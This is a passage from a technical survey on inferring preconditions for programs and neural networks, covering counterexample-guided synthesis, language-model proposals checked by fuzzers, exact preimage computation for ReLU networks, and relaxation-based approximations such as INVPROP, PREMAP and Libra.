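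Dinella and colleagues' tool was slightly less accurate than PROVISO, but they wanted preconditions that programmers can understand. One of the 39 methods divides by a large integer called val, so its precondition is that val is neither null nor zero. Daikon's precondition had 43 clauses and mentioned five irrelevant fields. PROVISO's was correct, but it tested for zero indirectly, by comparing two calculations on val that agree at zero and at a few other values. It needed more clauses to handle those other values.

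In a user study, 44 students and software engineers had to decide whether given inputs satisfied a precondition. The group that saw PROVISO's preconditions answered 79.7% of the questions correctly and took 205 seconds on average. The group that saw Dinella and colleagues' preconditions answered 88.8% correctly and took 151 seconds on average.

But people who read PROVISO's version were more accurate on two of the five preconditions in the study, by 80.6% to 68.6% on one and by a small margin on the other. In both, Dinella and colleagues' version calls another method and returns "false" if that call throws an exception, so a reader has to understand the other method as well. More than half of the checks that their tool inserted in the 17,871 methods call another method in this way, so the study's average probably overstates how readable the tool's preconditions are on ordinary code.

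### When a verifier supplies the next test

Unlike a test generator, which can miss a counterexample, a verifier can prove that none exists. *Learning Frameworks for Program Synthesis* (Saha, 2019) describes the general method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes a formula, and a verifier either proves it or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its data for the next attempt.

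LoopInvGen, the tool by Padhi and Millstein, works this way. One of its test programs doubles x for as long as x is less than y, while y can change to anything:

```
x := 1;
while x < y do
    x := x + x;
    y := any integer
assert x ≥ 1
```

To prove the assert, the tool needs a loop invariant, which has to hold at the start, stay true after every pass through the loop, and imply x ≥ 1 when the loop ends. The search could go as follows:

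1. The tool begins with the weakest condition that meets the last requirement, "x < y or x ≥ 1".
2. The verifier checks whether a pass through the loop preserves this condition, and finds that it doesn't. The state x = 0, y = 1 satisfies it, but the next state can be x = 0, y = 0, which does not.
3. The tool now needs a precondition for a single pass, with the candidate invariant as the postcondition. PIE, which builds features on demand, learns it from recorded program states and the counterexample. It might propose x ≠ 0, since x is at least 1 in all the recorded states.
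4. The verifier rejects this with x = −1, y = 0, which can lead to x = −2, y = −5. With this second bad state, PIE proposes x ≥ 1, and the verifier finds no counterexample.
5. Adding x ≥ 1 to the candidate reduces it to x ≥ 1. Doubling x keeps this true, and it holds at the start, where x = 1. The proof is complete.

The guess x ≠ 0 fitted all the data by coincidence. A tool that learned from a fixed set of tests could have returned it, but here it only added one round. The final invariant is also a sufficient precondition for the loop alone. If x is at least 1 before the loop, the assert holds whenever the loop finishes.

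The verifier needs a logical description of the code, and the 2017 version of LoopInvGen accepts only programs with a single loop and linear integer arithmetic. According to Saha, verification engines also scale poorly and need loop invariants. Saha therefore learned preconditions using a test generator instead of a verifier.

### Conditions proposed by a language model

A large language model can replace the learner and write a precondition from the code and its documentation. Its first answer is often but not reliably right. *Tratto* (2025) describes a Java method whose documentation calls one argument a "series index (zero based)". GPT-4 correctly derived series ≥ 0, but it also produced "generator == null || generator != null", which is always true, and a condition written partly in English that does not compile.

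Dinella and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on their 39 methods. It gave a safe and maximal precondition for 21 without examples, 23 with five of PROVISO's preconditions as examples, and 28 with five of their own. Even without examples, it did far better than Daikon, but it still did worse than both tools that go back to a test generator.

*FuzzFeed* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) combines the two approaches. A language model writes a precondition as a Java method, and a fuzzer, which runs code on large numbers of pseudo-random inputs, tests it. The fuzzer first searches for inputs that satisfy the precondition but make the program fail. If it finds none, it searches for inputs that violate the precondition even though the program succeeds on them. Any input that either search finds goes back to the model with a request for a correction.

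One example program takes three arrays, a, b and c. Its correct precondition is that a and b have the same nonzero length and that a is sorted.

1. GPT-4o's first attempt required the right lengths for a and b, and also that c be at least as long as a. The fuzzer found a failing input that satisfied it.
2. The model added that a must be sorted. The fuzzer then found a successful run with an empty c, so the condition on c was unnecessary.
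3. The model dropped the condition on c, but it also dropped the one on sorting. The fuzzer found another failing input.
4. The model restored the sorting condition, and both searches came up empty.

The third step shows why the fuzzer has to start again after each correction, since repairing one fault can bring back another.

King and colleagues tested the method on 70 small programs and compared the results by hand with preconditions they had derived themselves. These are the average numbers of correct preconditions over five repetitions, added up from their results for four groups of programs:

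| Model | Without fuzzing | With fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 (63%) | 60.8 (87%) |
| o4-mini | 66.6 (95%) | 70 (100%) |

In one case, o4-mini generated a condition that is correct for mathematical integers but wrong in Java, where large results wrap around. The fuzzer found the overflow, and the model corrected the condition.

The fuzzer helped much less with three programs that swap values in a loop. GPT-4o never got these right without the fuzzer and hardly improved with it. Random inputs never satisfied the very specific preconditions these programs required, so the search for failing inputs had nothing to test and wrong conditions passed.

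King and colleagues therefore call their results only "likely" valid and "likely" weakest. All 70 programs work on integer arrays, and the researchers wrote them from scratch so that the models could not have seen them in training. Newer models have replaced both of those tested and will probably make fewer mistakes on programs this small. Their results will still need checking, because a wrong condition can look as plausible as a right one.

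A stronger checker can replace the fuzzer. The 2026 method from the previous section, which synthesises specifications from tests, uses a model checker, though this can still miss failures outside its preset bounds. King and colleagues suggest adding a theorem prover to their method in future, which could prove preconditions that are otherwise only likely to be correct.

### Checking a precondition from any tool

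These checks apply whether the precondition comes from a learner, a static analyser or a language model:

1. Find out which failures the tool can detect. If it ran the code without a memory checker, test for buffer overflows separately.
2. Look in the code for constants and quantities that the tool's constraints cannot mention, and test the inputs at which they matter. In the division program, the constants 3 and 2 lead straight to x = 5.
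3. Search for bad inputs that the precondition accepts and for good inputs that it rejects. Neither search is enough alone, since "false" passes the first and "true" the second.
4. Count how many tests satisfied the precondition. If the number is zero or close to it, a search without failures is no evidence of safety. Construct some inputs by hand that satisfy the condition.
5. Find out why the tool stopped. It may have found a proof, run out of candidates to separate, or reached a time limit. Also check how it classified runs that timed out.
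6. Repeat the search with a different test generator, preferably one that uses another method to find inputs.
7. Run some of the inputs several times. If the outcomes differ, the user has to choose between a sufficient and a necessary precondition.
8. Evaluate the precondition by hand on a few inputs. If this means working through the original code, the condition may still be useful for filtering tests, but it will not help a programmer to call the code correctly.

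## Computing the exact precondition of a small neural network

Because a neural network has no unbounded loops, Dijkstra's rules for assignments, sequences and conditionals are enough to calculate its weakest precondition. The two-neuron network from the first section looks like this as a program:

```
if x1 + x2 ≥ 0 then h1 := x1 + x2 else h1 := 0;
if x1 − x2 ≥ 0 then h2 := x1 − x2 else h2 := 0;
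y := h1 + h2
```

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the postcondition is y ≥ 1. The calculation starts from the last line:

1. Before the last assignment, h1 + h2 ≥ 1 must hold.
2. Before the second conditional, the rule gives (x1 ≥ x2 ⇒ h1 + x1 − x2 ≥ 1) and (x1 < x2 ⇒ h1 ≥ 1).
3. The first conditional splits each of these cases again, depending on whether x1 + x2 is negative.

This leaves four cases, one for each activation pattern. An activation pattern records which neurons are on (passing their value through) and which are off (returning 0).

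| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | y | y ≥ 1 when | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≥ x2 | 2 × x1 | x1 ≥ 0.5 | 0.75 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 < x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 ≥ x2 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 < x2 | 0 | never | 0 |

Within one pattern, y is a linear expression in the inputs, so the postcondition cuts off part of the region along a straight line. The first row gives a trapezium and the next two give triangles. Their total area is 1.25, out of 4 for the whole square. In the picture below, inputs that satisfy the postcondition are marked B if both neurons are on, 1 if only h1 is on, and 2 if only h2 is on.

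```
   x2
  1.00 |  .  .  .  .  1  1  1  1  B
  0.75 |  .  .  .  .  .  1  1  B  B
  0.50 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  B  B  B
  0.25 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  B  B  B
  0.00 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  B  B  B
 -0.25 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  B  B  B
 -0.50 |  .  .  .  .  .  .  B  B  B
 -0.75 |  .  .  .  .  .  2  2  B  B
 -1.00 |  .  .  .  .  2  2  2  2  B
       +----------------------------
         -1           0           1   x1
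```

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that a function maps into it. A network's weakest precondition is the preimage of its allowed outputs, which here simplifies to "x1 ≥ 0.5 or x1 + |x2| ≥ 1". This region has a dent on the left, so no single convex polygon can represent it. For example, the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) both give y = 1, but (0, 0), halfway between them, gives y = 0.

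The failing inputs, however, form a single hexagon without dents. A tool that stores the failing inputs and takes the complement, as WP-Rahft does for programs, would need to store only this one shape. The hexagon has no dents because both weights in the last line are positive. If either weight were negative, the failing inputs could have a dent too.

### Why sufficient and necessary coincide

The network is deterministic and always finishes, so its weakest sufficient precondition and its strongest necessary one are the same set. The two differ when a tool approximates them. In the example, x1 ≥ 0.5 is sufficient but leaves out the tips of both triangles. The condition x1 ≥ 0 is necessary, and no smaller convex set contains the whole preimage, but it also includes (0, 0), which is outside the preimage.

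A preimage is useful for answering questions about infinitely many inputs at once. To check a single input, it is easier to run the network. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to approximate x²/20, using examples with x between −20 and 20. They computed the preimage of all outputs of 0 or less and found it empty, which proves that this network never returns a negative number.

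They also asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far outside the training data. The true function gives these outputs for inputs from 44.72 to 45.83 and their negatives, while the network gives them for inputs from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. Someone testing the network would have had little idea where to look for these inputs.

### Working back one layer at a time

Exact methods apply the same rules to whole layers. Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, start from a postcondition made of linear inequalities, which they write as b − Ax ≥ 0, and move it back through the network:

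- **Linear layer.** If the layer computes Wx + a, they substitute that for x, which gives (b − Aa) − AWx ≥ 0. This is Dijkstra's assignment rule in matrix form.
- **ReLU layer.** For each pattern of on and off neurons, they replace the values of the "off" neurons by 0 in the inequalities, then add the requirement that the "on" values are at least 0 and the "off" values at most 0. A layer with n neurons turns one set of inequalities into as many as 2ⁿ.
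- **Several sets.** The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so they can move each set back separately.

Forets and Schilling trace the idea to an algorithm by Frederic Maire that predates the use of ReLU. The idea applies to many kinds of network, because convolutions and average pooling are linear, and max(a, b) equals a + ReLU(b − a). A classifier often ends with a softmax layer, which turns its outputs into probabilities. Matoba and Fleuret omit this layer when only the chosen class matters, because softmax never changes which output is largest. Networks with curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, need an approximation first.

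### How the cases multiply

A network with 10 ReLU neurons has 1,024 on/off patterns, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Usually only a small fraction of them can occur. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Each region has one pattern, so 16 neurons can produce at most 137 of their 65,536 patterns. More inputs allow more patterns, and once a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2ⁿ can occur.

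Going backwards makes this harder to exploit, because the method splits a layer's values into cases before determining which of those values any input can produce. In experiments with wide layers, Forets and Schilling noticed that most of the resulting sets were empty.

Avoiding impossible patterns does not remove the worst case, since verification is NP-complete, a result Matoba and Fleuret credit to Guy Katz and colleagues (2017). Verification is this hard because a network can evaluate logical formulas. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". "Not a" is 1 − a, and adding up the clauses' values shows whether every clause of a formula is true.

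The inputs of a network can also lie between 0 and 1, but two more ReLUs per input are enough to detect such values. ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) is the distance of a from 0.5, and for a from 0 to 1 it equals 0.5 only when a is 0 or 1. A postcondition can require this sum to be 0.5 for every input and all the clauses to be true. Some input then meets the postcondition if and only if the formula is satisfiable, and deciding satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem.

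Computing a preimage is at least as hard as deciding whether it is empty, since anyone who has the preimage can check. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) notes that even counting the regions is #P-complete for a single hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

### Exact preconditions on slices of an aircraft network

Most exact results are for small networks with few inputs, and the usual test case is aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 networks. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), each has five inputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The inputs describe an intruding aircraft's position, heading and speed relative to the system's own aircraft. The five outputs correspond to "clear of conflict" and to weak and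 strong turns in either direction.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, compute exact weakest preconditions for such a network by fixing three inputs and letting only the intruder's position vary. Their method works forwards:

1. Start with the whole two-dimensional slice as one polygon.
2. At each ReLU layer, check whether any neuron is on in one part of the polygon and off in another. If so, cut the polygon along the line where that neuron's value is 0, and repeat with both parts.
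3. After the last layer, each polygon has a single linear formula for the outputs. Intersect it with the postcondition, for example "the output for a strong right turn is larger than the other four", and collect the results.

Because every polygon consists of real inputs, the method never examines an impossible pattern. It also does the cutting only once and can reuse the polygons for any number of postconditions. On a two-dimensional slice, cutting a polygon only requires finding two new corners. In higher dimensions, the number of corners can grow very quickly, and storing the faces instead makes rounding errors harder to control.

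Sotoudeh and Thakur tested eight slices with different headings and speeds. Each slice contained between 30,769 and 38,965 polygons and took 10 to 13 seconds to analyze. For comparison, they divided each slice into 10,000 squares and computed a sufficient precondition for each square from linear bounds on the network. This method took more than two minutes per slice and still missed part of the weakest precondition.

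The exact picture showed that the network wrongly advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder, when the intruder was in a band behind and to the left of the aircraft. Sotoudeh and Thakur removed the band from that slice by changing five of the network's weights. But their result covers only the heading and speeds chosen for the slice. Checking more slices can reveal more flaws, but checking a finite number of them can't prove that the network is safe for every heading and speed in between.

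Matoba and Fleuret wanted to replace a grid-based analysis with exact preimages, which give the exact boundaries between inputs that lead to different advice. An earlier analysis of a related system divided the inputs into small cells and found which advice the network could give in each. A cell that straddles a boundary counts as giving both kinds of advice, which makes some dangerous situations look reachable when they aren't. On an evenly spaced grid, Matoba and Fleuret found that at least 5% of the cells straddled a boundary with 40 divisions per input, and at least 1% with 200 divisions, which produce eight million cells.

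To get one, they trained smaller networks of their own. A single layer of 24 neurons agreed with the system's table of correct advice more than 97% of the time, after they used left-right symmetry to halve the problem. The preimages they plotted come from a network with only 16 neurons and about 96% accuracy, and they fixed the angle between the aircraft. They give no running times. They believe that computing a preimage takes about as much work as one verification, but they had not proved this. I doubt this holds in typical cases, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample, whereas computing a preimage requires finding every piece.

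### What size the newest exact methods reach

Recent methods list the regions much faster. *Hyperlyve* describes a tool of the same name that starts in one region, crosses each of its faces into the neighbouring regions, and continues until it finds no new ones. It then divides each region at the next layer. Each region can be divided independently, so many processor cores can work at the same time. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) uses a similar search, flipping one neuron at a time to find the neighbours.

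Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with two other exact tools, RPM and Relucent, on a 64-core processor with a limit of one hour. These are some of the results:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 s | 71.5 s | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s | 8.0 s |
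| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 s |

The number of neurons doesn't predict the difficulty well. LunarLander has more than twice as many neurons as Stanford Bunny but far fewer regions. The number of regions also depends on how much of the input space the tool has to search. Sotoudeh and Thakur found almost as many polygons in a single slice of an ACAS Xu network as Hyperlyve found regions in five dimensions, so Hyperlyve probably searched only a small part of the input space.

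These tools list regions, and computing a preimage still requires intersecting each region with the postcondition. That step is simple, but the result can be a condition with millions of alternatives joined by "or", too long for a person to read. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2025) avoids writing out the list by using hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope is a set described by linear equations in which some variables can take only two values, so one description can represent a very large number of pieces. The description is exact, but the hard part is checking whether the set is empty, which requires searching through those values.

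The computed precondition is also not always exact in practice. The formulas assume real numbers, while both the tools and the networks use rounded ones. Hyperlyve skips any region too thin to hold a ball of a chosen minimum size, and RPM gives wrong results when many neurons switch at the same point. A proof that must cover every input needs to account for these errors and omissions.

Researchers who need an exact preimage for comparison have mostly used tiny networks. *PREMAP* (2024) includes an experiment on a network with 20 hidden neurons because exact computation was feasible at that size. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports results for nine aircraft networks with 21 hidden neurons each. The exact preimages had 131 pieces on average, while an under-approximation built from linear relaxations, which avoid listing every region, had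 12 and took 1/564 of the time. A current enumerator would probably narrow that gap for networks this small. But an image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and therefore too many regions to list.

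## Approximating the precondition of a larger network

For networks with too many regions to list, linear relaxation bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. A tool can then work back from the output one layer at a time to compute linear lower and upper bounds on the whole network. The lower bound gives a sufficient precondition, and the upper bound gives a necessary one.

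The lines depend on the values that can reach the neuron. Let z be the value that enters a ReLU, and let l and u be the lowest and highest values of z for the inputs under consideration. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. In all other cases the neuron is unstable, and *PREMAP* uses these bounds:

α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1.

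### Lower bounds on the two-neuron network

In the network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, the values entering the two ReLUs both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. The postcondition is y ≥ 1. Setting both slopes to 1 gives y ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2 × x1. If 2 × x1 ≥ 1, then y ≥ 1 too, so x1 ≥ 0.5 is a sufficient precondition. Other slopes give other conditions:

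| Slope for h1 | Slope for h2 | Lower bound on y | Sufficient precondition | Area | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × x1 | x1 ≥ 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | 0 | 0% |

Coverage is the share of the exact preimage's area (1.25) that the condition captures. No choice of slopes gives a single condition more than 80% coverage, but joining the first three conditions with "or" gives the exact weakest precondition.

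The last row shows why a tool for preconditions can't simply reuse the method of a robustness verifier, which checks that an output stays above some value everywhere in a box of inputs. The best lower bound for verification is the one with the highest minimum. The bound 0 is therefore better than 2 × x1, because it matches the true minimum of y, while 2 × x1 falls to −2 at the left edge of the square. But the slopes that are best for verification give "false" as the precondition.

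If the last line of the network were y = h1 − h2, a lower bound on y would need the upper line for h2, because a larger h2 makes y smaller. In a deeper network, the tool picks the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its coefficient, substitutes it, and repeats this one layer back at a time until only the inputs remain. This is Dijkstra's backward substitution with a pair of lines in place of the two cases of each conditional.

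### Upper bounds and splitting

For values between −2 and 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so y ≥ 1 is possible only if x1 ≥ −1. Every point in the square satisfies this, so the necessary precondition excludes nothing and has an area of 4.

Cutting the square at x1 = 0 makes the lines tighter. In the left half, the values entering the ReLUs range only from −2 to 1, so the upper line becomes (z + 2)/3. This gives y ≤ (2 × x1 + 4)/3, so y ≥ 1 now requires x1 ≥ −0.5. The same calculation excludes nothing in the right half. The two halves together give the necessary precondition x1 ≥ −0.5, with an area of 3.

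### INVPROP: using the postcondition inside the network

The tool can still improve the left half without another cut. Since no input with x1 < −0.5 can meet the postcondition, the tool can ignore those inputs when it calculates l and u. The remaining values range from −1.5 to 1, the upper line becomes (z + 1.5)/2.5, and the postcondition requires x1 ≥ −0.25. Another round gives x1 ≥ −0.125. Each round halves the distance to x1 ≥ 0, the tightest necessary precondition that a convex shape can express. This wouldn't work without the cut, because the first round would exclude nothing and leave the ranges unchanged.

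INVPROP, the algorithm that Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) present in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, applies this idea to every layer:

1. Compute l and u for every neuron from the input box alone.
2. Starting at the last hidden layer and moving back to the inputs, recompute each l and u for only those inputs that could meet the postcondition.
3. Choose some directions in the input space. For each direction, compute how far the preimage can extend. This gives one flat face of the necessary precondition.
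4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the faces keep moving inwards.

Ordinary relaxation computes a layer's bounds from the layers before it. INVPROP also uses the later layers, so it needs several rounds.

A standard solver for linear programs could do step 2, but it would have to run twice for each neuron in every round. INVPROP uses Lagrange multipliers instead. To find the lowest possible x1, it adds γ × (1 − y) to x1, where γ is a number of at least 0. If an input meets the postcondition, 1 − y is at most 0, so the sum is no larger than x1. Any lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on x1 for those inputs. In the left half of the square, with the first upper line and γ = 1.5:

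x1 + 1.5 × (1 − y) ≥ x1 + 1.5 × (1 − (2 × x1 + 4)/3) = −0.5

This again gives x1 ≥ −0.5, without a solver. With γ = 0, the method does not use the postcondition and reduces to ordinary relaxation. Because the bound is valid for every γ ≥ 0, a graphics processor can improve γ and the slopes step by step and stop at any time.

In one experiment, Kotha and colleagues used a network that classifies points in the plane into two classes or marks them as outliers, meaning points unlike its training data. They over-approximated the set of points that the network does not mark as outliers, with 40 directions:

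| Method | Area, relative to the exact preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, one convex shape | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, one convex shape | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, square cut into four | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

The exact solver loses to the cheaper method because the preimage has dents, which four shapes can follow more closely than one.

Repeated tightening matters most when the same network acts many times in a row. On a control problem with ten steps, it shrank the over-approximation by about four orders of magnitude. But the time needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, while the time for ordinary relaxation grows linearly. The method is also limited by the number of faces the over-approximation needs. A box in d dimensions has only 2d faces, but a rounder shape needs far more, and Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work poorly on such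 shapes when there are many inputs.

### PREMAP: splitting until the coverage is high enough

PREMAP can produce sufficient or necessary preconditions. For a sufficient one, it works like this:

1. Compute a lower bound for each part of the postcondition over the whole input box. The inputs where all these bounds are high enough form a polytope (a bounded polyhedron).
2. Estimate the coverage by sampling random inputs. Stop if it has reached the target.
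3. Otherwise, pick the piece of the input space where the polytope misses the largest volume of good inputs, and split it in two. The split can be a cut through the range of one input, or it can separate the inputs that turn some neuron on from those that turn it off.
4. Compute a new polytope for each half, choosing the slopes that make it as large as possible. Go back to step 2.

On the two-neuron network, a run with a coverage target of 95% could go as follows. The first polytope is x1 ≥ 0.5, with 80% coverage. PREMAP then splits on the second neuron, along the line x1 = x2. Below the line, h2 is exactly x1 − x2, and the best condition is still x1 ≥ 0.5. Above the line, h2 is 0, and the condition becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Together, the two conditions raise the coverage to 90%. All the missing inputs are below the line, so PREMAP splits that piece on the first neuron. The two new pieces have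 the conditions x1 ≥ 0.5 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1, which bring the coverage to 100%.

Step 4 needs to improve the slopes gradually, but a small change of slope usually leaves the number of samples inside the polytope unchanged. PREMAP therefore replaces the count with a smooth score that also reflects how close each sample is to satisfying the conditions. It uses a similar score to decide which input to cut, because the polytope is often empty in early rounds and every possible cut then looks equally useless by volume alone. On three control networks, the smooth score reduced the number of pieces by 44% and the running time by 51% on average, compared with the tool's 2023 predecessor.

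The forerunner also made little use of a split beyond fixing the sign of z at the split neuron. If a piece contains only inputs with z ≤ 0 at some neuron, PREMAP can add a positive multiple of z to the lower bound. This can only lower the bound at that neuron, but it also changes the coefficients that the tool carries back to earlier layers, where it may reduce the errors by more than the bound was lowered. On a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, this raised the coverage from 16.5% to 75.1% when every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

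*PREMAP* compares the tool with a newer version of INVPROP that can also find sufficient preconditions. The target was 75% coverage:

| Controller | Inputs | Hidden neurons | INVPROP | PREMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 128 | 81 pieces, 20 s | 25 pieces, 13 s |
| Lunarlander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 128 | 256 pieces, 325 s | 12 pieces, 8 s |
| Dubinsrejoin (joining a lead aircraft) | 8 | 512 | 295 pieces, 361 s, only 44% | 20 pieces, 13 s |

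INVPROP computes tighter bounds within each piece, so the gap probably comes from PREMAP's choice of where to split. The two methods are compatible, and the paper suggests combining them in future work.

### How this differs from analysing a program

PREMAP needs several polytopes to describe a preimage with a dent, just as WP-Rahft needed several polyhedra joined by "or" to describe a V-shaped set of bad inputs. PREMAP gets its polytopes by splitting. Both methods can stop after any round with a valid result.

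A network has no loops, so analyzing it requires no widening. If PREMAP splits on neurons, it must eventually finish, because a network has only finitely many. Once every neuron is stable in every piece, the relaxation is exact. The method is therefore complete in theory, but on a large network it would reach any realistic time limit long before it finished splitting.

The biggest practical difference is that networks usually have a bounded box of real-valued inputs, so a tool can measure how much of the preimage it has found. The integer programs in earlier sections mostly have unbounded inputs. For the division program, both x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 6 admit infinitely many inputs, and there is no natural way to calculate what percentage of x ≠ 5 each one covers. PI-Horn can determine whether its condition is exact, but not whether an inexact condition is nearly complete.

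### What coverage measures

For a sufficient precondition T, coverage is the volume of T divided by the volume of the exact preimage. PREMAP doesn't compute the exact preimage, but it can estimate the preimage's volume by running the network on random inputs and counting how many meet the postcondition. The linear bounds guarantee that every input in T meets the postcondition (apart from rounding errors), but the coverage figure is only an estimate.

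This distinction matters when the estimated coverage is near 100%. In one test on the digit classifier, a leading robustness verifier could not determine within its time limit whether any change of up to 0.04 per pixel would alter the prediction. PREMAP returned two polytopes after three seconds, with an estimated coverage of 100%. This does not prove that the prediction is robust, since the samples could miss a tiny group of inputs outside both polytopes that change the prediction.

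*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) added confidence intervals to the estimates. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most of the paper's tasks. The paper's tool, PREMAP2, can also give some inputs more weight than others. This is useful for images because volume treats all inputs as equally likely, and most combinations of pixel colours look like random noise. A precondition can therefore cover a large share of the volume but few realistic images.

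Even a realistic weighting doesn't help against an attacker. If a sufficient precondition covers 90% of the good inputs, the attacker still needs only one bad input outside the precondition.

For a necessary precondition, the same ratio is at least 1, and a value close to 1 can be misleading. Björklund and colleagues accept any ratio up to 1.1. Many of their image classifiers still give the right answer for more than 91% of all possible changes to part of an image. In those cases, the condition "true" meets the target even though it rules out no inputs.

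The two kinds of approximation are more informative together. For the network that marks outliers, PREMAP2 found a sufficient precondition with 90% coverage in 6.9 seconds and a necessary one with a ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds. These two preconditions sort the points into accepted, rejected and undecided, as PI-Horn does with a program's inputs.

### Libra: finding the inputs where a classifier is biased

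Some requirements compare several runs of a network, so no postcondition on a single output can express them. *Causal fairness*, for example, requires that changing a sensitive input, such as age, never changes the network's decision. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool called Libra that finds the inputs for which this holds.

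The basic idea is to compute a precondition for each decision and compare the preconditions. Suppose a network denies credit if the amount is over 10,000 and the applicant is over 60, and approves it otherwise. If we ignore age, a denial is possible for any amount over 10,000, and an approval is possible for any amount. The two preconditions overlap above 10,000, so the decision depends on age in that range.

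Computing exact preconditions for the whole input space would take too long, so Libra first runs a cheap forward analysis:

1. Calculate with intervals which neurons are always on or always off in the current box of inputs.
2. If only one decision is possible in the box, it is fair. If at most U neurons are still unstable, keep the box for the backward analysis.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half along an input that is not sensitive. If this would make a side shorter than a limit L, set the box aside.
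4. Group the remaining boxes by the neurons they have in common that are always on or always off. For each group, work backwards from each decision with unions of polyhedra. The groups are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.
5. In each box, remove the sensitive input from the conditions and look for overlaps.

Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has four hidden neurons and two inputs, the amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, the forward analysis does the following:

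| Amount | Unstable neurons | What Libra does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | cuts at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | keeps the box |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4 | cuts at 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | keeps the box |
| 0.75 to 1 | more than 2 | sets it aside, since a cut would go below L |

The backward analysis then proves that the network is fair for amounts up to 0.5 and finds bias between 0.54 and 0.75, which is 21% of the input space. It reaches no conclusion about the top quarter. To try to resolve it, a user can raise U or lower L and continue with that box alone.

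Libra resembles the program analysers that combine forward facts with backward conditions, and it translates the network into a program of assignments and if-statements. Its forward pass plays the same role as the search for possible activation patterns in exact methods. With U = 2, the backward analysis considers at most four cases per group, compared with 16 for the whole network.

PREMAP2 can check a different kind of fairness, based on how often two groups receive a favourable decision. Björklund and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden neurons to predict high incomes without using the person's sex as an input. Their average figures put the favourable share at no more than 0.532 for women and no less than 0.669 for men. This guarantees a difference of only 0.137, which doesn't support their conclusion that the difference exceeds their threshold of 0.15.

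### What more inputs do to the cost

Cutting every input range in half once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs, which is 4 for the two-neuron network and 256 for the spacecraft controller. A digit image has 784 pixels, so it would need about 10²³⁶ boxes. Choosing the cuts carefully avoids most of these, but PREMAP chooses them by computing a trial approximation for every input. With hundreds of inputs, this can exceed the memory of a graphics processor.

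Splitting on neurons scales better, because the number of neurons does not depend directly on the number of inputs, but it is worse for small problems. On a narrow range of inputs for the pole-balancing controller, PREMAP reached its target with 3 pieces when it split on inputs and 106 when it split on neurons. Splitting on one input can make many neurons stable at once, whereas splitting on a neuron is only certain to make that neuron stable.

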